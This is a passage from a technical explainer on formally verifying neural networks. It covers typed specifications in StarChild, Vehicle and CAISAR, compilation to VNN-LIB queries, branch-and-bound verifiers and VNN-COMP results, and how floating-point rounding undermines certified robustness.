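| Both near 0 | 0.24 and 0.24 | about −17,564 | 0 |

The mixed case has almost no margin, since a change of 0.001 in one input moves z by about 17.6. The property fails with a tolerance of 0.25, because the inputs 0.25 and 1.25 then count as near 0 and near 1, but z is about +349 and the gate returns 1.

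With a tolerance of 0.25, no other weights would let a single node with a sigmoid or a threshold meet the requirement. The pairs (0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.25) would both have to give 0, while (0.75, 0.75), which lies halfway between them, would have to give 1. The node would therefore need a higher weighted sum at the halfway point than at either of the other two, but the sum there is the average of the other two sums, so it cannot be higher than both.

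### The function called "Sigmoid"

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is always strictly between 0 and 1. At z = −2 it is about 0.12, but the README asserts that the gate's output there is exactly 0. The assertion can hold only if the library's `Sigmoid` is a simpler function.

The README does not give its formula. The talk paper mentions replacing activation functions with straight-line pieces and credits the technique to Kokke and colleagues' paper on the two libraries. One natural candidate is the tangent to the sigmoid at z = 0, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. It reaches 0 at z = −2, which would make 0.24 the largest tolerance for which this gate passes. That fits the numbers in the README well, but the library may use a different function.

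The substitution does little harm for this gate. The true sigmoid exceeds 0.5 only when z is positive, so it also satisfies a weaker assertion, that the output stays below 0.5 whenever an input is near 0. The true output is 0.12 only at the corner of the region, and it falls to a few billionths if one input drops by 0.001.

In a network with several layers, each layer passes its approximation error to the next, so engineers can't calculate the combined effect from a single weighted sum. They must then either prove a bound on the error or deploy the simplified network that the solver checked. StarChild's proofs also assume exact real numbers, while the Keras models that its script converts use rounded arithmetic.

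### Why the method did not scale

Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz illustrate the problem of size with a classifier of handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixels, passes them to 128 hidden ReLU nodes and returns ten scores, so it has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 weights and biases. They call this the smallest reasonable network for the task, and a network that processes images from a car's camera must be far larger.

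Every pixel feeds all 128 hidden nodes, and every hidden node feeds all ten outputs. A formula written out in full therefore contains each pixel at least 1,280 times, and about a million pixel references in total. Komendantskaya and colleagues expected a formula this large to be too much for any SMT solver. Naming each hidden value would shorten the formula, but the solver would still have to handle the separate cases of 128 ReLU nodes.

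Activation functions with exponentials, such as the sigmoid, add a separate difficulty. Z3 can reason about multiplication of unknowns, though more slowly and less reliably than about linear arithmetic, but this isn't enough for exponentials. The prover MetiTarski does handle them, but according to its documentation there is "very little hope" beyond four or five continuous variables, and the digit classifier has 784.

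StarChild includes two example models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and its README reports that F* "chokes up" on the larger one. One model's file name indicates 100 inputs, 64 ReLU nodes and ten outputs, which comes to 7,114 weights and biases, about a fourteenth as many as in the digit classifier. The pictures have 784 pixels, so they must have been compressed to 100 values before training.

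Other tools met similar limits. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, reports that some dedicated tools built on SMT solvers can handle only 10 to 20 neurons in the hidden layers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general-purpose software verifiers solved fewer than 10% of the benchmark problems in each of four categories that contain whole networks. Specialised network verifiers do much better because they exploit the structure of the layers.

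### How programmers cope with refinement types

Kokke and colleagues wanted people to be able to use StarChild without learning about SMT solvers, and the workflow in Komendantskaya and colleagues' slides ends with "Type check and relax!" Studies of Liquid Haskell, the checker behind Lazuli, suggest that users can ignore the solver only when the check succeeds.

Liquid types are refinement types whose conditions stay within a logic that a solver can decide. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 developers. Twelve were new to Liquid Haskell and worked through a tutorial and an exercise in sessions of up to two hours. The other seven had used it in their own projects, which they presented and discussed.

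All seven experienced users had trouble with error messages. One described a typical message as "5 is not less than 4", which is true but doesn't help locate the faulty line. Another recalled a complete proof that took about five hours to check. A third had seen Z3 run indefinitely without returning an answer, and a fourth pointed out that some functions, including non-linear ones, can't be translated directly into the solver's input language. To locate faults, one user cut down the solver's formulas by hand, which requires the same knowledge that StarChild was meant to make unnecessary.

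A successful check can mislead too. Several newcomers wrote postconditions that were true but too weak, such as that removing an item makes a queue shorter, rather than shorter by exactly one. One experienced user added a definition that contradicted another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every property in the program passed. Similarly, if the tolerance in StarChild were negative, no number would count as truthy or falsy, and every network would meet all four robustness assertions.

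Small notation mistakes also cause trouble. In the Lazuli README, the `Truthy` type names its value `v`, but its condition refers to `x`. One of the newcomers in the study made a similar mistake and had to ask for help because the error message was so cryptic.

Four of the seven experienced users had chosen Liquid Haskell partly because the solver saved them from writing proofs by hand. Those who stopped using it mostly did so because their new projects needed no proofs or used another language. Gamboa and colleagues caution that their counts do not measure how common each difficulty is. But the newcomers they studied already knew Haskell, so an engineer who has only used Python would have more to learn.

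*What Challenges do Developer Face when using Verification-Aware Languages?* finds, from an analysis of forum posts and a survey, that these languages have steep learning curves. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* argues for using Liquid Haskell in everyday programming but concedes that the technology is not ready yet.

### Continuous verification

In the talk paper, Komendantskaya and colleagues respond to the problem of scale by questioning the assumption in ordinary verification that programmers must prove the particular program they wrote correct. With a neural network, many different sets of weights work about equally well, and usually nobody minds which of them goes into the product. If a network doesn't satisfy its type, or is too large to check, engineers can train another one and deploy that instead.

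They call this cycle of training and checking continuous verification. Between rounds, the engineers might remove nodes, replace a curved activation function with straight-line segments, or add a penalty for violations to the training loss. The cycle may go on indefinitely if the network keeps learning from new data.

Two AND gates illustrate the idea. The gate in the slides has weights of 0.5, a bias of −0.9 and a simple threshold at zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 it only just passes, because inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give a sum of exactly 0, which still counts as 1. With a tolerance of 0.24 it fails, because 0.76 and 0.76 give −0.14, whereas the gate in the StarChild README passes. Both gates answer correctly on all four combinations of 0 and 1, so testing on the training data would not distinguish them. The gate from the slides fails the type check, and the engineer replaces it with the one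 from the README.

Komendantskaya and colleagues compare this to program synthesis, in which a tool receives a type and searches for a function that has it. Training would replace the search. This was a proposal in 2020, and they noted that it still lacked a synthesis algorithm inside a typed language to run the cycle automatically.

The cycle of training and verification is not guaranteed to end. An engineer who asked for a one-node AND gate with a tolerance of 0.25 would get a counterexample after every round of training, and could not tell from any of them that a single node can't meet that tolerance. A company that verifies a small version of a network and ships the large original has proved nothing about its product unless it also proves that the two behave alike.

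Ecosyste.ms lists the StarChild repository as created in January 2020 and last changed in March 2023. The owner archived it on 5 September 2023, which made it read-only. Komendantskaya's group moved on to Vehicle, a specification language separate from the one used to write the rest of the software. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle as keeping dependent types but leaving the proof about the trained weights to a specialised network verifier.

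## An image classifier: from typed specification to solver query

Like Vehicle, the specification tool CAISAR checks types itself and relies on a network verifier for the proof. Both tools translate each specification into VNN-LIB, the standard language for verifier queries. The verifier reads the query together with the trained network, which is in a separate file in the standard ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format.

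This section follows one requirement on a handwritten-digit classifier from source text to verdict. For each image in a dataset, changing the pixels by up to 0.01 each must not change the label.

### The specification in Vehicle

Cordeiro and colleagues print this specification for both tools. With small edits, the Vehicle version reads:

```
type Label = Index 10
type Image = Tensor Rat [28, 28]

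@network
mnist : Image -> Tensor Rat [10]

validImage x       = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1
boundedByEpsilon p = forall i j . -0.01 <= p ! i ! j <= 0.01

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
advises x i = forall j . j != i => mnist x ! i > mnist x ! j

robust : Label -> Image -> Bool
robust label image = forall p .
    boundedByEpsilon p and validImage (image + p)
    => advises (image + p) label

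@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat
@dataset
images : Tensor Image [n]
@dataset
labels : Tensor Label [n]

@property
robustness = foreach i . robust (labels ! i) (images ! i)
```

`Index 10` contains the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row i and column j. The user supplies files for the network and the two datasets, and Vehicle infers n, the number of pictures, from the datasets. The last line produces one result per picture. The same specification works for any other network of this shape and any set of labelled pictures.

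The printed extract has two errors, corrected above. The arguments to `advises` are in the wrong order, and the last line calls an undefined function, `robustAround`. Vehicle's type checker would reject both before any solver started, because a label is not a 28-by-28 tensor and an undefined name has no type.

### The same requirement in CAISAR

CAISAR builds on WhyML, a typed specification language from ordinary program verification, and adds types for vectors, trained models and datasets. In simplified form, its version of `robust` is:

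```
predicate robust (m: model) (eps: t) (l: Label.t) (e: FeatureVector.t) =
  forall x: FeatureVector.t.
    has_length x (length e) ->
    FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds x ->
    bounded_by_epsilon (x - e) eps ->
    advises label_bounds m x l
```

The arrow `->` means "implies". The logic is the same as in Vehicle, but the type `FeatureVector.t` does not record a size, so the programmer has to add a condition that both pictures have the same length.

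| Mistake | Vehicle's types | CAISAR's types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label in the place of a picture | Rejected | Rejected |
| A 32-by-32 picture for a 28-by-28 network | Rejected | Accepted, because the type has no size |
| The label 10, when the classes run from 0 to 9 | Rejected | Accepted, because the range is a separate value |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Accepted | Accepted |

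The mistake in the last row is dangerous because every network would pass. If a pixel has the value 200, no change of 0.01 can bring it into the range from 0 to 1, so the precondition never holds. A negative tolerance in StarChild has the same effect. A run-time contract like DL Contract's test for unscaled data would catch the mistake.

CAISAR can send a specification to many verifiers, while Vehicle connects to far fewer. Cordeiro and colleagues say CAISAR supports specifications that involve several networks. But Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, who work on Vehicle, describe CAISAR as limited to specifications that use one network once, unless the user first merges the networks into a single file. Their paper, *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, presents Vehicle's compiler.

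### From "every change" to a search

Suppose one picture in the dataset shows a 7. Vehicle compiles the requirement for that picture as follows:

1. As with Property 3 of ACAS Xu, it turns "for every p, if P then Q" into a search for a p that satisfies P but not Q.
2. It pushes the "not" inwards until only plain comparisons remain. `advises` requires the score for 7 to be higher than each of the nine other scores. A counterexample therefore needs only one of nine things to happen: the score for 7 is no higher than the score for 0, or no higher than the score for 1, and so on.
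3. It replaces the call to the network with new variables, X for the input and Y for the output, and records that X = image + p.
4. VNN-LIB permits no variables except the network's own inputs and outputs, so p has to go. The compiler solves the equation to get p = X − image and substitutes this everywhere.
5. It splits each comparison between tensors into comparisons between single numbers.

For a pixel with the value 0.5, the limit on p becomes 0.49 ≤ X ≤ 0.51. A pixel with the value 0 cannot go below 0, so its bounds are 0 and 0.01. In slightly simplified notation, the query looks like this:

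```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X Real [28,28])
  (declare-output Y Real [10]))

(assert (and (<= 0.00 X[0,0])  (<= X[0,0]  0.01)))
...
(assert (and (<= 0.49 X[14,9]) (<= X[14,9] 0.51)))
...
(assert (or (<= Y[7] Y[0]) (<= Y[7] Y[1]) ... (<= Y[7] Y[9])))
```

`advises` calls the network twice in each of its nine comparisons. A naive compiler would therefore give the verifier 18 copies of the network, and each extra copy can multiply the solving time. The compiler that Daggitt and colleagues describe merges calls whose inputs must be equal, which leaves one copy.

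Eliminating the user's variables is harder when the specification transforms them in other ways. In one example from Daggitt and colleagues, the specification passes a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ to a network as its inputs x₀ and x₁. The compiler must solve both equations together to get a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. The standard method for n such equations takes about n³ steps in the worst case, or about 480 million for 784 pixels. Vehicle's compiler avoids most of this work by first trying to solve for the whole tensor at once, as in step 4. For robustness specifications with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. When Daggitt and colleagues made the compiler work pixel by pixel instead, it soon became too slow to use.

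### What the compiler cannot translate

Step 1 fails when a specification alternates between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every picture there is a brightness correction after which the network gives the right label". A counterexample is a picture for which every correction fails. VNN-LIB can express the search for a picture but not the condition "every correction fails", so the compiler stops with an error. The two nested `forall`s in the digit specification don't cause this error, because negation turns both into searches.

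Non-linear terms fail only in some cases. Suppose a specification changes the contrast by an unknown factor c and adds an unknown p, so that X = c × (image + p). A solver for linear equations cannot isolate c and p because the equation multiplies them together. Daggitt and colleagues designed the compiler so that a stronger algebra solver can replace the linear one, which would allow more non-linear terms. If a non-linear condition remains in the finished query, the user also needs one of the few verifiers that accept such conditions.

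### The faults of VNN-LIB

In the original version of VNN-LIB, every pixel is a separate variable. Each pixel needs one line to declare it and one for each of its two bounds, so a 28-by-28 picture takes 2,352 lines for the input alone. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the full robustness query as "a couple of thousand lines" long, though the property takes one line of mathematics. A dataset of 100 pictures needs 100 such queries.

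Length is one of four faults they list. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the standard that fixes much of the rest.

| Fault | Original version | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressiveness | One network per query, no access to hidden nodes, and "for every" must be negated by hand | Several networks and hidden layers, but still no quantifiers |
| Length | Separate variables and bounds for every pixel | One variable per tensor, but still separate bounds for every pixel |
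| Rigour | No official grammar or definition of what a query means | Formal grammar, type system and semantics |
| Datasets | No way to refer to a data file | Unchanged |

Human readers still need a higher-level language such as Vehicle or CAISAR. But the new version gives the compiler an exact target, so someone could in principle prove the translation correct. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that their translation is sound and leave a formal proof for later.

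The old restrictions also affected what people verified. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so one power-grid benchmark includes the formulas for its safety limits in the network itself. The verifier therefore checks a larger network than the one that predicts the power flows.

ONNX remains a weak point because its documentation is imprecise. For example, it defines the convolution operator with the sentence "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX precisely, but Roy and colleagues report that it has announced no release date. They define VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to a list of what any network format must provide, including the exact function that each model computes. This makes the query language precise, but someone still has to define exactly what an ONNX file means.

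### How a network verifier reaches a verdict

A verifier calculates limits on what the network can output. As an example, take a network with two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b).

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2.5. Many verifiers begin with an attack, which adjusts the inputs step by step to increase y. The highest value it can reach is y = 2, for instance at a = b = 1. The attack therefore finds no counterexample, but this does not prove that the requirement holds for every allowed input.

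The simplest proof method computes an interval for the result of each operation. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, which gives y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method treats the two nodes as independent. They can't both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only if b = 1 and the second only if b = −1.

A better method keeps track of the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

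y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b cancels, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem according to whether a ReLU is active.

| Case | Output | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b ≤ 0 | y = ReLU(a − b) | 2 |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | y = 2a | 2 |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | y = a + b | 2 |

Every possible input falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 2 and the requirement holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive, but the verifier needed only three cases because, when the node for a + b was inactive, the interval for a − b was enough to prove the bound.

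This method is called branch and bound. The verifier stops splitting wherever a quickly computed bound settles the question, and it can skip any ReLU whose input cannot change sign. If a lay between 0.5 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.1, both ReLUs would always be active and y would be 2a. Many ReLUs are fixed in this way when the input region is small. In the worst case, though, each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases.

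For the digit 7, the verifier calculates an upper bound on Y[j] − Y[7] for each of the nine other digits j. If all nine bounds are negative, no counterexample exists. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of current limits. In 2025, it had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen and colleagues). In 2026, 13 tools took part and the main track had 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem has a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark should total no more than six hours.

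The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with straight-line bounds like those above and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. One benchmark of tiny text classifiers accounts for 1,080 of these problems, and without it the share solved is 91%. The table gives the winner's results on six other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases per network | Time per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
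| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds on average | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
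| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The CORA benchmark comes closest to the digit example. It includes networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. These networks have more than five times as many weights as the digit classifier that Komendantskaya and colleagues thought too large for an SMT solver. The winner solved 84% of the problems in this benchmark, but a problem counts as solved if the tool either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Most of the winner's answers were counterexamples, and it proved robustness in only 25 of 180 cases.

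The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the network's size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but left 77 problems unsolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply computed values by one another and use functions with exponentials, which straight lines fit less closely. The selection of problems also matters, since the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a basic method could already prove.

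Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, but the competition also includes other properties. One benchmark requires that a network's prediction of an aircraft part's remaining life respond to sensor readings in a consistent direction. Another covers the stability of a small drone's controller, and a third requires that a network for looking up database records keep its error within a limit.

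Making an image classifier robust also reduces its accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. For changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, one network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 checks across the benchmark's six networks.

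The verifiers themselves make mistakes. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. The tool in fourth place, NeuralSAT, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer problems were robust, but a program that always answered "robust" could have done equally well. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier, because they removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample.

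Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. This is good evidence that its answers to those problems are correct, but it does not prove that the verifier is sound. The verifier is part of the trusted base unless it produces a certificate that a simpler program can check. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the deployed network rounds its results.

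### The distance to large language models

The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and 124 million weights, at least 1,600 times as many as any transformer in the competition. GPT-3, released a year later, has 175 billion weights.

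*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a bounding method to test whether the smallest GPT-2 still predicts the same next token (a word or part of a word) after small changes to the numbers that represent the input. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The bounds include a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random tests and attacks found no errors. Choosing the factor by testing gives strong evidence that the certificates are correct, but not a proof.

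Even a strict proof of this kind would cover only one token after one fixed text. A chatbot's reply contains hundreds of tokens, and each depends on those before it. Developers also have no formula for what makes a reply acceptable, and better verifiers would not supply one.

### What a proof around known pictures covers

The digit specification has a similar gap, because robustness is a substitute for a formula that nobody has. Most arrays of 784 numbers look like static, and there is no reason to require any particular label for them. Cordeiro and colleagues use "data manifold" to mean the inputs a network will receive in operation. No one can define this set exactly, so specifications usually replace it with a small region around each picture in a dataset.

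These regions are very small. If a handwritten 7 moves one pixel to the right, some pixels at the edge of the stroke change from nearly 0 to nearly 1, about a hundred times the permitted change of 0.01. The shifted picture is outside the region, so the proof does not apply to it. The same is true of a 7 in someone else's handwriting, unless all 784 pixels match to within 0.01.

Engineers cannot fix this by enlarging the regions. A grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 differs from any other picture by at most 0.5 per pixel, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the specification would require the network to label it as a 7, as a 1 and as every other digit in the dataset. Well before the tolerance reached 0.5, the regions would contain pictures that people could not read.

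The dataset also becomes part of the specification. If someone has labelled a 7 as a 1, the specification requires the network to output 1 throughout the region around that image, and a verifier will report a correct output of 7 as a fault. No type prevents this, because 1 and 7 are both valid labels.

If a verifier certifies 66% of a random sample of pictures not used in training, about 66% of new pictures from the same source should pass the same check. This estimate does not identify which pictures will pass, and it no longer holds if the camera or the people writing the digits change. A system could also run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives. The true label would be unknown, so the check could show that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

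Some specifications replace the box of pixel changes with a more realistic set. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network takes a picture of a digit and slants it by a variable amount, and the classifier must give the right label for every slant in a given range. The winning verifier proved this for 64 of the 72 problems and found counterexamples for the other 8. A slant can change many pixels by far more than 0.01, so these proofs cover variations that the pixel box leaves out. Each proof still covers only one known picture and the distortions of it that the second network produces. The second network also learned to slant digits from data, and the specification treats its output as a correct picture of a slanted digit.

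## Verified networks on real hardware: rounding errors and proof certificates

Most network verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers. The program that runs on a phone or in a car uses floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. A proof about the real-number network may therefore not hold for the program.

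A 32-bit floating-point number has a precision of about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so a computer cannot store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

| Sum | After the first addition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) | −10⁸ + 1 rounds to −10⁸ | 0 |

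Over the real numbers both sums equal 1. Every node in a network computes a sum like this, often with hundreds of terms, and the mathematical definition of the network does not fix the order of addition. The terms are usually much closer in size than in this example, so rounding changes only the last few digits of a score, but that is enough to change the label when the two highest scores are nearly equal.

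### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier checks and the code and arithmetic used to run it. Rounding is one cause, and they list several others that change the operations or their order.

| Source | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Conversion to ONNX | Developers largely rebuild the network by hand in the format that verifiers read, and no tool proves that the two versions agree. ONNX also leaves the order of operations open. |
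| Parallel execution | Processor cores add up parts of a sum separately, and the order can vary from run to run. |
| Algorithms chosen at run time | The software picks the fastest of several methods for a convolution, and each method rounds differently. |
| Fused layers | The framework merges neighbouring layers to save time, which replaces their weights with newly calculated ones. |
| Approximate library functions | Standard functions such as the exponential do not always return the closest number that the computer can store. |

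Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which accuracy differed by 2.9% when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and another that found a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. The first figure includes differences in training and the second includes camera noise, so neither measures the effect of rounding on a trained network.

The gap can also produce false alarms. Some counterexamples that verifiers found on competition benchmarks disappear when the network runs on the same input in floating point.

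### Counterexamples to certified robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether certified robustness holds despite rounding errors. They trained one network on MNIST's handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and checked both with MIPVerify, a verifier that turns each robustness question into an optimisation problem. From each dataset they took 32 pictures around which MIPVerify had certified the network as robust.

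They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify only just reported robustness, then searched the permitted region for an input that the running program labelled differently. They repeated the search for five of the ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Method of convolution | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
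| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster but rounds less accurately, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. A user who lets the software choose the algorithm would not know which of these rows applies.

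Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each picture to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of certificates fail on ordinary pictures. A verifier with looser bounds would have rejected the moved pictures. CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but for none of the dimmed ones.

Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin exceeds the rounding error. That error may be much larger in some networks than in others.

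Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers can miss harmful behaviour if they ignore how a network will run. None of the eight verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks.

Some of those verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations, to keep their bounds correct for the real-number network. In October 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* still described leading verifiers as discarding the details of the deployed computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify that computation.

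### Bounds that include rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding by keeping an interval for each intermediate result, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. For the sum in the first example, the intervals depend on the order:

| Order | After the first addition | Final interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) | −100,000,000 to −99,999,992 | 0 to 8 |

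Both intervals contain the true answer, 1. But if the verifier uses the first order and the program uses the second, the program returns 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the program's output if the verifier uses the program's exact order of operations and precision. The guarantee fails if the order is unknown or changes between runs, and sorting the numbers by size first does not restore it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is computationally intractable in general.

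A cruder bound holds for every order of addition. In the example, each addition introduces an error of at most 4, so the result of two additions is within 8 of the true answer. In a large network these error bounds accumulate over many sums and layers, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. This approach also covers only reordered additions, so a method such as Winograd, which computes different intermediate values, needs a separate analysis.

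Exact arithmetic in the verifier would help only if the deployed program also used it, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic. They recommend stating which implementations each verifier's results cover. A small controller that runs operations in a fixed order on one processor core could match a covered implementation more easily than a server with graphics cards.

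Developers can also make the run itself more predictable by using reproducible operator libraries, which make different machines produce identical results, but *TAO* (2025) reports that these libraries slow execution and require engineering effort. TAO instead accepts any result within a tolerance that it sets for each operator, partly from worst-case bounds and partly from measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operator and checks it. This can show that someone ran the agreed network to within the tolerance, but not that the network is robust.

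### Networks that calculate with whole numbers

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and intermediate values with small integers, usually of 8 bits. Developers do it mainly to save memory and power, but it also removes most of the uncertainty about rounding, because integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available memory. The remaining rounding steps are part of the network's definition, so a verifier can model them exactly.

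Jia and Rinard describe a related method that still uses floating-point hardware. Suppose weights and inputs are restricted so that every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01, and the hardware's error never exceeds 0.004. Rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then recovers the exact sum.

The proof has to be about the quantised network, because quantisation changes the function the network computes. Verifiers for real-number networks do not accept integer networks directly, so researchers use SMT solvers that reason about individual bits, or integer optimisation solvers. For some networks with one-bit values, verification reduces to a problem in Boolean logic.

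Using integers does not make verification easier in theory. Verification is NP-complete for real-number ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Its methods also check the robustness of quantised networks several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, so verification can be useful despite the poor worst case. Engineers who can choose a small network's number format can quantise it to get a precise target for verification, but they need to check that the coarser numbers have not reduced accuracy too much.

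### Verifying the code itself

General-purpose software verifiers analyze the program instead of the mathematical network. ESBMC and CBMC translate C code into a formula that represents each number by its bits, including the rounding after each operation. If the code adds 1 to −10⁸ before adding 10⁸, the formula gives 0, just as the program does. A proof about this formula holds for the running program as long as the compiler preserves the order of operations and the processor follows the floating-point standard.

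Sena and Song (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, applied this approach to integer and floating-point networks. They report that in tests on 52 cases, most runs on small and medium-sized networks took minutes.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) is a broader test of software verifiers, with 32 neural networks in plain C and 607 safety properties. The leading verifiers gave some wrong verdicts and struggled with the larger networks and with C's mathematical library, which they only partly supported.

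*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that by 2025 most of the tools gave far fewer wrong verdicts or none, and attributes this to the benchmark. Scale remains the obstacle, and even the most successful tools leave a large majority of the benchmark unsolved. The paper proposes adapting the branch-and-bound search and straight-line bounds of network verifiers to floating-point arithmetic and adding them to software verifiers.

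For now, Cordeiro and colleagues consider automated testing more effective on this kind of code, although tests cannot prove that the code has no faults. Software verifiers also need the source code of every library the network uses. A developer may have this for a microcontroller but rarely for the closed libraries of a graphics card.

### Networks inside a theorem prover

An interactive theorem prover lets users define a network, its arithmetic and its specification in one language. Earlier projects formalised networks in the provers Isabelle/HOL, Coq and Imandra. *TorchLean* (2026) does so in Lean and lets users choose what the type name `Float32` means.

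One version reproduces 32-bit arithmetic bit for bit, including infinities and the "not a number" value. Lean can run it, so it is suitable for checking certificates. Another version treats each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, and covers only finite numbers. It is suited to general theorems, such as a bound on a network's total rounding error.

Lean also has built-in floating-point numbers, which are much faster because the processor handles them directly. But Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, cannot verify claims about their results. A user who relies on them has to add them to the trusted base or validate their results separately.

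Specifying the arithmetic in the type prevents the common mistake of treating a theorem about real numbers as one about 32-bit numbers. It does not guarantee that the theorem holds on a particular machine. If a graphics card adds the terms in a different order from the Lean definition, someone still has to prove that the difference is harmless.

### A certificate for "no counterexample exists"

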